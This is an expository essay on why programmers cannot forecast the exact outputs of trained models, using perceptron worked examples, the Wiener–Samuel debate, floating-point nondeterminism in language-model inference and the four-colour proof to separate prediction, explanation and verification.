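# Why programmers cannot forecast what self-learning algorithms will do, and what follows for accountability and verification

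## The argument and its terms

A self-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that no programmer chose. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score. The finished program then handles inputs that were not among the examples. Such programs translate text, steer cars and hold conversations. People wrote every instruction the computer follows, but they often cannot say what the finished program will output for a particular input until they run it.

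*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), an essay on computers in morally loaded settings, argues that making an algorithm does not give the maker a perfect grasp of its ramifications or its effects on the world. It rejects the assumption that, because a program is a list of instructions, whoever writes them ought to know what happens when a machine follows them exactly. *Mind the Gap!* (2023), which applies the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of communication to AI, goes further and argues that machine-learning results are interesting precisely because people cannot anticipate them.

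One common explanation is that the computation between the programmers' instructions and the output is too long for any person to carry out, so nobody can know the result until the machine has produced it. Some people conclude from this that programmers cannot answer for what self-learning algorithms do, or that nobody can check them. Some steps in this argument are much better supported than others.

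### Basic terms

An algorithm is a list of exact instructions for turning an input into a result, such as the steps of long division. In a conventional program, the instructions are about the task itself. A payroll program, for example, multiplies hours by an hourly rate because somebody wrote that rule. Mao and Hong (2025), in *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, describe this as ordinary engineering, where an engineer selects the rules and can therefore say how the product will behave.

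A learning algorithm is a procedure, also written by programmers, that adjusts a system's parameters to fit data or earn reward. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the system turns inputs into outputs. Training is the process of adjusting them, and the objective is the measure of success that guides it, such as the share of examples the system gets right. The resulting program is a trained model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, contrast such models with software that relies on hand-written instructions. The contrast is fair if it refers to instructions for doing the task, which programmers do not write for a trained model. They still write the instructions for training and running it.

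A run, also called "inference", is one use of a trained model to turn an input into an output. For a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, both input and output consist of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the program usually picks one using a random number. The program then adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the extended text. A page of text takes many hundreds of these steps.

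### One rule, two programs

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is the simplest artificial neural network. A perceptron with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, has three parameters: the weights w1 and w2 and a constant b. It outputs 1 if w1x1 + w2x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise.

The learning algorithm starts with all three parameters at 0 and goes through the examples in a fixed order. If the output is right, nothing changes. If the output is 0 and should have been 1, the algorithm adds x1 to w1, x2 to w2 and 1 to b. If the output is 1 and should have been 0, it subtracts the same amounts. *The Perceptron*, a University of Edinburgh lecture (Keller, 2025), gives the general form of the rule, which multiplies every correction by a constant called the learning rate. Here the learning rate is 1.

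Suppose the perceptron is learning AND, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and sees the inputs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1). On the first pass every sum is 0, so it outputs 0 each time. Only the output for (1,1) is wrong, and the correction sets all three parameters, w1, w2 and b, to 1. On the second pass (0,0) gives a sum of 1, so the output is wrong and b falls to 0. Then (0,1) also gives 1, which is wrong, so w2 falls to 0 and b to −1. The input (1,0) gives a sum of 0, which is right. The input (1,1) also gives 0, which is wrong, so w1, w2 and b become 2, 1 and 0. The passes continue until one produces no errors.

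The data for OR differ in two rows out of four, because the right output for (0,1) and (1,0) is now 1. The same rule, from the same start and in the same order, takes a different path:

| After pass | AND data: w1, w2, b | OR data: w1, w2, b |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | 2, 1, −1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2, −1 | 1, 1, 0 (no errors) |
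| 5 | 2, 1, −2 | |
| 6 | 2, 1, −2 (no errors) | |

The same learning algorithm, with no change to its code, produces different programs from the AND data and the OR data. The AND program outputs 1 when 2x1 + x2 − 2 is above 0, and the OR program outputs 1 when x1 + x2 is above 0. Given the input (0,1), the AND program outputs 0 and the OR program outputs 1.

The programmer could have known much of this beforehand. As Keller explains, the rule always reaches zero errors in a finite number of steps if a straight line can separate the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0, and such a line exists for AND and OR. The programmer therefore knows how the trained model will treat the four training examples without doing any of the arithmetic above. The final parameters are harder to predict. A worked example in McGraw Hill's *Neural Networks* (2004) uses the AND data with the same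 start and order, but makes one small change of convention by always counting a sum of exactly 0 as an error. Training then settles after 32 steps at w1 = 3, w2 = 2 and b = −4.

Both versions compute AND correctly, but they can disagree on inputs that were not in the data. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.4, the program from the table gets 2 + 0.4 − 2 = 0.4 and outputs 1, while the textbook's gets 3 + 0.8 − 4 = −0.2 and outputs 0. Someone who knew the rule, the data and the guarantee would still have had to work through the corrections, or find a cleverer method, to predict the output.

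### The argument

With these terms the explanation from size becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Programmers prescribe the learning algorithm, the data and the objective.
2. These, together with the input and any random numbers that the program draws, determine every output.
3. The steps that lead to an output are too many for a person to carry out.
4. No shortcut gives the result with much less work.
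5. So programmers cannot predict particular outputs.

People draw two further conclusions from (5):

6. So programmers are not accountable for the outputs.
7. So nobody can verify the system.

Premise 1 is loosely true. Programmers choose the collection of data, but nobody has read every example in it. Bengio and colleagues put the number of examples in the first stage of training at billions or trillions. Premise 2 allows for chance by counting the random numbers among the causes. Mao and Hong write the output of such a system as y = f(x, ξ), where x is the input and ξ is whatever varies at random. Recording ξ and using it again with the same x should produce the same y.

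*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a stronger claim related to premise 3, but about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. It compares a person, who can hold about seven items in short-term memory, with a machine that could hold a trillion. The argument above requires only that the arithmetic inside existing models, with their billions of parameters, is more than a person could do.

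The argument needs premises 3 and 4 together, because a computation with too many steps to follow by hand can still be predictable if there is a shortcut. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million takes about a million additions, but a schoolchild who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can find the answer, 500,000,500,000, in a minute. Shortcuts exist for learning algorithms too. An example is training a perceptron on the data for "exclusive or", where the right output is 1 if exactly one input is 1. To get (0,0) right, the perceptron needs b to be no greater than 0. To get (0,1) and (1,0) right, it needs w2 + b and w1 + b both to be above 0, so their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b, must also be above 0. To get (1,1) right, it needs w1 + w2 + b to be no greater than 0. Subtracting this last expression from the sum shows that b must be above 0, which contradicts the first requirement. The algebra therefore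 shows, without anyone running the learning algorithm, that it will go on making corrections forever.

Conclusion 5 claims that programmers cannot learn the particular output without carrying out the computation, which is why the argument depends so heavily on premise 4. Programmers can run the trained model on a given input today, record the random numbers, and correctly announce what it will output when a customer tries the same thing tomorrow. For the argument's purposes, this counts as a rehearsal rather than a forecast, because somebody has already carried out the whole computation.

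Bengio and colleagues agree that developers find it difficult to predict how their models will behave, but they offer a rival explanation that has little to do with the length of the computation. One reason they give is that the training objective captures only part of what developers want, so a model that has learned to predict the next word is not necessarily an accurate and helpful product. Another is that the safeguards developers add later may fail on unusual inputs, such as a prompt in a language that is rare in the training data. They cite the large number of parameters as a reason for a different difficulty, explaining an output after the fact. If they are right, a person who could do arithmetic at any speed could predict each output, but the model would still not do what its developers meant it to do.

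Neither (6) nor (7) follows from (5) alone. To reach (6), one must add that people are accountable only for outputs they could have predicted exactly. This is a strong principle, which would excuse someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking. To reach (7), one must add that checking a system requires predicting its outputs one by one. Writers on the subject often do not go as far as (7). *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), for example, describes unpredictability as complicating verification and recommends extensive testing across many scenarios, which would be pointless if verification were impossible.

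### Determined, predictable, explainable, verifiable

A good deal of confusion comes from sliding between four properties that an output or a system can have separately.

An output is determined if the program, its parameters, the input and any random numbers fix it, whether or not anyone knows what it is. Nobody knows the digit of pi in decimal place 10^30, but it is determined, and a short program would produce it given enough time. The *Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* blurs this point when it contrasts machine learning with "deterministic software", as though the problem with a neural network were that its outputs are not determined. A trained network that draws no random numbers is as deterministic as a payroll program. Engineers cannot test every case of conventional software either, since even a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible pairs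 of inputs.

An output is predictable if someone can state it before the run. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), a glossary based on a structured survey of experts, separates predictability from reliability because failures can be predictable. A car that stops every time it meets fog is unreliable, but anyone with a weather forecast can predict when it will fail.

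An output is explainable if someone can say, after the fact, why the system produced that output and no other. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes a research field of that name, gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. Suppose a technician reads the robot's log and finds that wet leaves had hidden the kerb. This may fully explain the failure, but it does not follow that anybody could have forecast it that morning. People can also predict mistakes they cannot explain. Students who use a chatbot for homework can learn from experience which kinds of question it will get wrong, without knowing why.

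A system is verifiable if someone can establish that it meets a stated requirement. Suppose the AND program from the table accepts any numbers from 0 to 1 as inputs, and the requirement is that it never outputs 1 when x1 is 0.5 or less. With x1 at most 0.5 and x2 at most 1, the sum 2x1 + x2 − 2 cannot be above 0, so the output is always 0. This proof covers infinitely many inputs without listing their outputs. But it depends on a clear requirement, which may be harder to get for general-purpose systems than a list of outputs. Mao and Hong point out that for most real-world inputs nobody can say in advance what the expected output should be, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* likewise lists the lack of a specification as a long-standing problem. This obstacle would remain even if every output were known beforehand.

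### Exact and statistical prediction

The word "predict" can mean two things. Exact prediction means stating the output for a particular input before the run. Statistical prediction means stating how often a kind of output will occur over many runs. If a program prints random digits, nobody can predict the next digit exactly, but a statistical prediction that about one in ten will be a 7 is still possible.

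Conclusion 5 concerns only exact prediction. For a chatbot, that would mean predicting every token of the answer, which hardly anyone needs. Users who could predict every move of a chess program would have no use for the program. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends predicting indicators such as success or safety instead of full behaviour, and treats the novelty of outputs as part of the reason for using these systems.

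Statistical predictions can be coarse or fine. The same paper imagines six self-driving systems, A to F, that all have an average degree of success of 62.5 per cent. System A's results depend on how winding the road is and system B's on how thick the fog is, so a simple formula with one variable gives a good estimate for any trip. Estimates for C and D need both variables. The failures of E and F follow no simple pattern, if they follow any. A passenger who knows the route can therefore decide sensibly whether to travel in A, but may have only the average to guide a decision about E.

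## Whether a machine can only do what its programmers put into it

People argued about premises 1 and 2 (what programmers prescribe and what determines the output) long before anyone trained a large neural network. They usually asked whether a machine can do anything its programmers did not put into it.

### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that the mathematician Charles Babbage planned but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing discussed her remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as an objection to the idea of a thinking machine.

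One version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replies that machines often surprise him because he works out what to expect too hastily. He assumes that the voltage is the same in two places, forgets that he assumed it, and then finds that the machine has done something else. He suggests that people who think machines cannot surprise us are making a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians. They assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Nobody immediately sees the final parameters of the AND perceptron, for example.

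Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021) that Turing replaced originality with surprise. A person can be surprised by a mistake in their own arithmetic without having done anything original. She contrasts this with "move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that no expert had anticipated and that made experts rethink the game. But even this was one of the legal moves. She argues that originality requires an ability to challenge shared expectations while still making sense to the people who hold them, and she thinks today's learning machines lack it. She may well be right, but only surprise matters for prediction. If programmers cannot tell which legal move is coming, it makes no difference whether that move is original.

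Turing proposed writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, partly with reward signals that make recent behaviour more likely and punishment signals that make it less likely. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent, whereas programmers in ordinary computing try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step.

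### Wiener's argument from speed

Turing's surprises did no harm, because he could find out afterwards where his guess had gone wrong. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), worried about cases in which discovering the mistake afterwards would be too late. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejects the popular belief that a machine can produce only what was put into it, and the reassuring conclusion people draw from it, that they can always step in and change what a machine is doing.

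Wiener grants that, in principle, people may sooner or later be able to understand any machine they build. But machines carry out many tasks far faster than a person can follow. To prevent a bad result, somebody has to understand what the machine is doing while it can still be stopped. Even a complete explanation comes too late once the task is finished. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can no longer sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it.

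This argument requires a weaker premise than the argument from size does. Premise 4 is that there is no shortcut to the result. Wiener has to assume only that a person cannot reach the result in the time available, which may be true even if the same person could reach it in a week.

Not all of Wiener's examples support his point about speed. A driver who notices a wall too late to brake does have a problem of speed. But Wiener also describes the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt because of unsold bottles. An owner whose factory has been overproducing for six months has had plenty of time to notice. His mistake was to set the wrong goal and not check the results. Wiener recognizes the problem of goals himself. He says that if a process is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine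 is the one they really want.

A second computer can partly solve the problem of speed by running a copy of the program beforehand and showing the operator what happens. But this requires somebody to know the inputs in advance, which a driver does not. Whether the outcome can be predicted faster than by running the program depends on whether the program is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to its later states.

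### Samuel's reply and his checkers program

Wiener's main evidence was that IBM's checkers-playing machines could learn to beat the person who had programmed them. Arthur Samuel, who wrote that program, published a refutation four months later in *Science*, where Wiener's article had appeared. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the central passage. Samuel writes that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have, he argues, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thinks anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

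Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he describes the field as neither a myth nor a threat to man, and in comments he drafted on Wiener's work (1981), he calls Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession".

Samuel's program is a good test of his claim, because he left a detailed account of what he put into it and what came out. He explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer cannot play by following every possible game to its end. He put the number of choices at about 10^40, which would take 10^21 centuries to consider even at three choices every billionth of a second. Instead, the program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It then worked backwards to find the best next move, assuming the opponent would always pick the move leading to the lowest score.

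The score was a sum of terms, each multiplied by a weight. Each term compared the two sides on one feature of the position, such as how many squares a side could move to or how well it controlled the centre. Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage because it defined the task. He notes that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and practice would have made it better at giving pieces away. He supplied 38 other terms, of which the program used 16 at a time and held 22 in reserve. The program had to find the weights for these terms, including whether each should count for or against a side.

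The program did this by looking ahead, which gives a better estimate than scoring the board as it stands. Suppose the sides have equal pieces and the only other terms that matter are mobility, with a weight of 4, and control of the centre, with a weight of 2. If the program is 3 ahead on mobility and 2 behind on the centre, the score is 4 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 8. On its next turn the program looks ahead and arrives at a score of 14. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +6, so the earlier score was probably too low. Mobility, which raised the score, should have had more weight, and the centre, which lowered it, should have had less.

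The program delayed this change and kept a running record of how well the sign of each term's contribution matched the sign of delta. It gave the largest weight to the term with the strongest correlation and scaled the other weights down from there. After each move, it put a mark against the term with the weakest correlation. When a term had eight marks, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

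The weights changed so much during the first series of 28 games that at least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point. The program played extremely badly at first, but after about 20 games some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel reports that it could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, while Wiener says 10 to 20 hours. But Samuel was not a champion, and a later version, which *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes as greatly improved, still could not outplay checkers masters. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work nevertheless gave people the false impression that checkers was a solved game.

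Samuel could stop his checkers program or restore its earlier settings whenever he liked, even after it began beating him, and it usually took about 30 seconds over a move. Its victories therefore don't establish Wiener's conclusion that such machines escape the completely effective control of the people who made them. Checking the program's reasons for a move would have been much harder. The computer needed 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 terms, so it could score up to 4,000 positions in those 30 seconds. A person scoring one position a minute would need about 67 hours to do the same.

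### Two meanings of "put in"

To say that a programmer put something into a machine can mean that it follows logically from what the programmer supplied, or that the programmer knew about it. Samuel supplied the rules of checkers, the list of terms and the method of adjustment, and he knew all three. The weights followed from these and from the games that the program played, but he did not know them. His summary of the work describes the correct signs and weights as unknown. If he had known them, he could have entered them directly instead of using ten hours of computer time to find them.

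The rules of chess show the same difference without any computer. They define how the pieces move and when the game is over, and they therefore also entail, for every position, which moves are best against perfect defence. A child can learn the rules in an afternoon, but nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position, even though the rules entail the answer.

Samuel's sentence is true as a claim about what follows logically, in which case it amounts to premise 2, but his own program is a counterexample to it as a claim about what the programmer knows. Wiener was attacking only the claim about knowledge, since he allowed that people could eventually understand any machine they built. The two men therefore disagreed less about machines than about how reassuring it is that outputs follow from instructions.

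On that question Wiener has the better case. Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977), adapted from an early anthology on AI, quotes a researcher who says it is true that computers can do only what they are programmed to do, but that this "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it". A programmer can write general rules for adaptive behaviour without being able to grasp what they will lead to after millions of operations and much contact with the outside world. Samuel's choice is between magic and an illusory will, which also leaves out Turing's point, made ten years earlier, that people can be surprised by what follows from rules they wrote themselves.

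Programmers can even put in instructions without knowing it. Samuel mentions that a programming error disabled one of the learning steps during part of his second series of tests. The computer followed its instructions exactly, but they were not the ones he thought he had written.

Samuel's claim about intentions is more defensible than his claim about outputs. He chose the goal by fixing the piece-advantage term, and every adjustment the program made served that goal. He could therefore know the program's purpose without knowing how it would play. But knowing the goal does not rule out bad results, because the owner of Wiener's bottle factory also knew his goal.

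People other than the programmers also put things into a machine. An opponent's moves helped determine what Samuel's program did next, and the two perceptrons in the earlier example came from the same code and differed only because of their data. Premise 2 allows for this by listing the data and the input among the causes, but these examples are another reason to call premise 1 only loosely true.

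### What chance adds

Nothing so far has depended on chance, but in practice programmers usually let the computer draw a neural network's starting parameters at random. If the AND perceptron starts with w1 = 0, w2 = 2 and b = 0 instead of three zeros, training ends after three passes with w1 = 1, w2 = 1 and b = −1. This program also computes AND correctly, but for x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.5 it gets 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2 and outputs 1, while the original program gets 1.4 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.1 and outputs 0. A programmer who did not know the starting values could not say which output to expect.

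The program also uses chance when it picks each token of a language model's answer. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the answers often differ anyway.

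Part of the cause is rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In one demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

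This would not matter if the computer always added in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab traces the differences in language models to the way companies serve many customers at once. A server groups requests into batches and processes each batch together. Batch size affects how the software splits up long sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. A customer who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different rounding errors because other people were sending more requests the second time. The lab rejects a common explanation, that many processors work at once and the order depends on which finishes first. Its researchers repeated one large matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time.

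To see how much this matters, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to a version of Qwen3, a language model with 235 billion parameters. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, until they stated where Feynman was born. There, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". The researchers then replaced the parts of the software whose order of addition depended on batch size. After that, all 1,000 answers were identical.

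The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it is weak evidence of how often other answers would vary. The before-and-after comparison is still strong evidence for the cause, because changing the order of addition removed every difference. The fix makes the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same diagnosis and describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the fix.

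An error in the last digit of a number can change the birthplace a model gives for a person from "Queens, New York" to "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different text. Turing thought that digital machines were free of this kind of sensitivity. He wrote that in the physical world, moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, while small errors in a digital machine stay small. He was right about the hardware, where a slightly low voltage still counts as a 1. But a stored number with a different last digit puts the machine in a different state, and the difference between two states can grow.

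This doesn't refute premise 2, but it does mean that "the input" has to include more than the customer's prompt. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server gives exactly the same answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests from all users. Customers see variation because they cannot know what other people are asking. A rehearsal is also harder than it first appeared, because programmers who want to announce an answer in advance must control the order of addition as well as record the random numbers.

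### Learning after release

Running a program beforehand shows a programmer what it will output later only if the program stays the same, but some systems keep learning while people use them. Samuel used both kinds in practice games between two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after each of its own moves, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. Samuel also used Alpha for games against people.

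A language model whose developers fix its parameters at release resembles Beta. It can use what someone typed earlier in a conversation because that text is part of the input, but the conversation does not change its parameters. Developers who test the model are therefore testing the program that customers will use.

A system that learns in use resembles Alpha. It may give different outputs for the same input on Monday and Friday, even without random numbers, because its parameters have changed in between, and Monday's tests were then run on an earlier version of the program. Samuel switched off Alpha's learning before comparing its play with the recorded games of masters. People who play against such a system also help to train it, and they can make it worse. Samuel found that opponents' bad play often led the program to make the wrong adjustments, so he had to reduce the adjustments it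 made after positions that turned out better than expected.

Turing noted that a learning machine can seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and it is hard to see how such rules could change. His answer is that learning changes only lesser rules, which are valid for a time, and he suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a learning system, the learning algorithm stays the same while the parameters change. Premise 2 therefore still holds for a system that learns in use, as long as the input includes everything the system has received since its release. Part of what the programmers lack is information about who will use the system and what those people will do, which they could not get by calculation.

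### Whether unpredictability requires randomness

A short program can be unpredictable to people who see only its output, even if it has no random element. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried, though somebody with the instructions could have worked it out by hand. Turing also remarks that people cannot normally tell by watching a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine that makes its choices from the digits of pi will look much the same.

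Thinking Machines Lab's experiment leads to the same conclusion for a large language model whose instructions and parameters are open to inspection. After the fix, all 1,000 answers were identical, so anyone who had seen one could predict the rest. But nobody had written out the first answer before the model produced it. Removing chance made a trial run a reliable guide to later runs, but it did not provide a way to forecast the answer without running the model.

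Someone who could do unlimited arithmetic could predict the output of a long deterministic computation, but not the output of a program that picks its tokens using random numbers nobody knows in advance. This unpredictability does not depend on the number of steps, because a program that tosses a fair coin once and prints the result is just as unpredictable. The argument from size must therefore be about the unpredictability that remains when the random numbers are known.

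## Computations too large for a person to follow

Premise 3, that the steps leading to an output are too many for a person to carry out, applies to large neural networks but not to the smallest trained models. Anyone can work out the output of the AND perceptron with two multiplications and two additions. The number of steps a large network takes is easy to estimate.

### The arithmetic of one token

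To compute the perceptron's sum, w1x1 + w2x2 + b, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a total, so each weight requires two operations. A large neural network consists mostly of sums like this one, with the results of some feeding into others. A common rule of thumb is therefore that a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to produce one token. The rule leaves out some work, such as relating the newest token to all the earlier ones, which takes more operations as the text gets longer.

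Active parameters are the ones that the model uses for a particular token. Many recent models divide most of their parameters into groups, and a small part of the network selects a few groups for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025), the documentation for a language model whose parameters anyone can download, gives a total of 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. (The company now recommends the model's successor, Mistral Large 4, for new projects.)

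Two operations for each of 41 billion parameters make 82 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would need about 2,600 years. An answer of 500 tokens would take 1.3 million years. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now let models generate intermediate steps before giving a final answer, so the answer may be only a small part of the work. Another 5,000 tokens of intermediate steps would take the same person 13 million more years.

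Training takes far longer. For each token of training text, the learning algorithm computes the model's prediction, then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. The forward part takes about two operations per active parameter and the backward part about four. Training a model with 41 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. If all 8 billion people alive shared the work and each did one operation a second, they would need almost 10 million years.

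Even if these rough figures were ten times too high, nobody could do the work alone. Premise 3 is therefore true of large language models, at least for a person without a computer.

### Opacity

Philosophers of science had already come across this problem in computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called it "epistemic opacity" in his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), and in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009) he distinguished a weaker and a stronger sense of the term. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything in the process that is relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of this.

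If a company keeps a model's parameters secret, the model is opaque to its customers in the weaker sense, and publishing the parameters may end that opacity. Publication is not enough for a model as large as Mistral Large 3, because although anyone can look up any of its parameters and check any single multiplication, nobody can go through all of them.

In a 2016 article on machine learning, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or government hides how its system works. The second is lack of training, because most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and character of machine learning itself. Only the third can support the argument that programmers can't predict a system's outputs because its computations are too large to follow. Programmers can see their own system's parameters and read code, so neither secrecy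 nor lack of training explains the difficulty.

Burrell's third source combines two problems. One is scale, which premise 3 describes. The other is that a trained model's parameters do not correspond to the concepts and reasons people use when they think about a task, so a person might follow every step and still not understand the result. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar difficulty. Weinberg says that someone whose computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape, but would not know how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it. The second problem may be one reason to agree with Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, that Humphreys's definition is too narrow. But it mainly makes outputs hard to explain. Someone who could follow every step of a run without understanding any of it could still say what the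 output would be.

### The four-colour theorem

Long before large language models, mathematicians argued about a computation that nobody could follow. In 1852, Francis Guthrie conjectured that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this four-colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

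In their account of the proof, Appel and Haken assume that some maps need five colours and look for a contradiction. If such maps exist, one of them must have the fewest countries. If this smallest map contained a country with only three neighbours, merging that country with one of its neighbours would give a map with fewer countries, so four colours would be enough for it. When the two countries are separated again, the three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves a fourth for the country in the middle. The original map would then need only four colours, which contradicts the assumption, so the smallest map cannot contain a country with three neighbours. An arrangement of countries is "reducible" if an argument of this kind shows that the smallest map cannot contain it.

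Every map of the relevant kind has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours, so it would be enough to show that countries with two, three, four and five neighbours are all reducible. Alfred Kempe, a barrister, thought he had done this in 1879, but his argument for five neighbours was wrong. Appel and Haken replaced that case with a list of 1,482 larger arrangements. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that all of them were reducible.

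To test an arrangement, the computer goes through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. Each extra country in the ring roughly triples the number of colourings. The largest rings in the proof have 14 countries and 4,782,972 colourings. About 200,000 remain if colourings that differ only by swapping colours count as one, and the program considered each several times. The whole project took 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel and Haken also analysed about 10,000 parts of maps by hand to construct the list of arrangements. They thought someone could check this construction by hand in a couple of months, but that checking the computer's tests by hand would be virtually impossible. The journal's referees checked the tests with an independent program.

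In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing the concept of proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Traditionally, a proof convinces people, a person can survey it, and mathematicians can write it out in a formal language. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because checking all of it would take more than a lifetime. Mathematicians have to trust that the computer worked properly, and they do so for empirical reasons, as a chemist trusts a measuring instrument. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was the first piece of mathematics that people knew only through experience.

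Secco and Pereira also describe the replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. To Teller, a good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if it is too complicated for him to follow, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof depends partly on experience but denied that this was new, since calculation has an empirical side whether a person or a machine does it. Edward Swart pointed out that proofs by cases range from those with a few cases, which people can check in their heads, to those that need a computer. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only through experience, but thought that a computer's report of a proof could be more trustworthy than a person's.

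People's reactions to the proof give some support to Prawitz's view. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, says that people worried about errors in the computer code, but nobody seemed to worry about the 10,000 parts analysed by hand, although Appel's 13-year-old daughter had done much of that work. Appel recalled that when Haken's son gave a talk on the proof, people over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

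Teller seems right about what a proof is, since a chain of valid steps remains valid however long it is. But Tymoczko was right that people's knowledge of the theorem depended on a machine. When a programmer learns a model's output by running it, that knowledge also depends on a machine.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, and they suggest a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if people can check every step, and globally surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Nobody can check every colouring in the four-colour proof by hand, but its plan fits into a few paragraphs, and anyone who understands that plan knows that the theorem follows if all 1,482 tests succeed. Programmers likewise understand the general plan of a language model, but they cannot use it to predict whether the model's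 next word will be "Queens" or "New".

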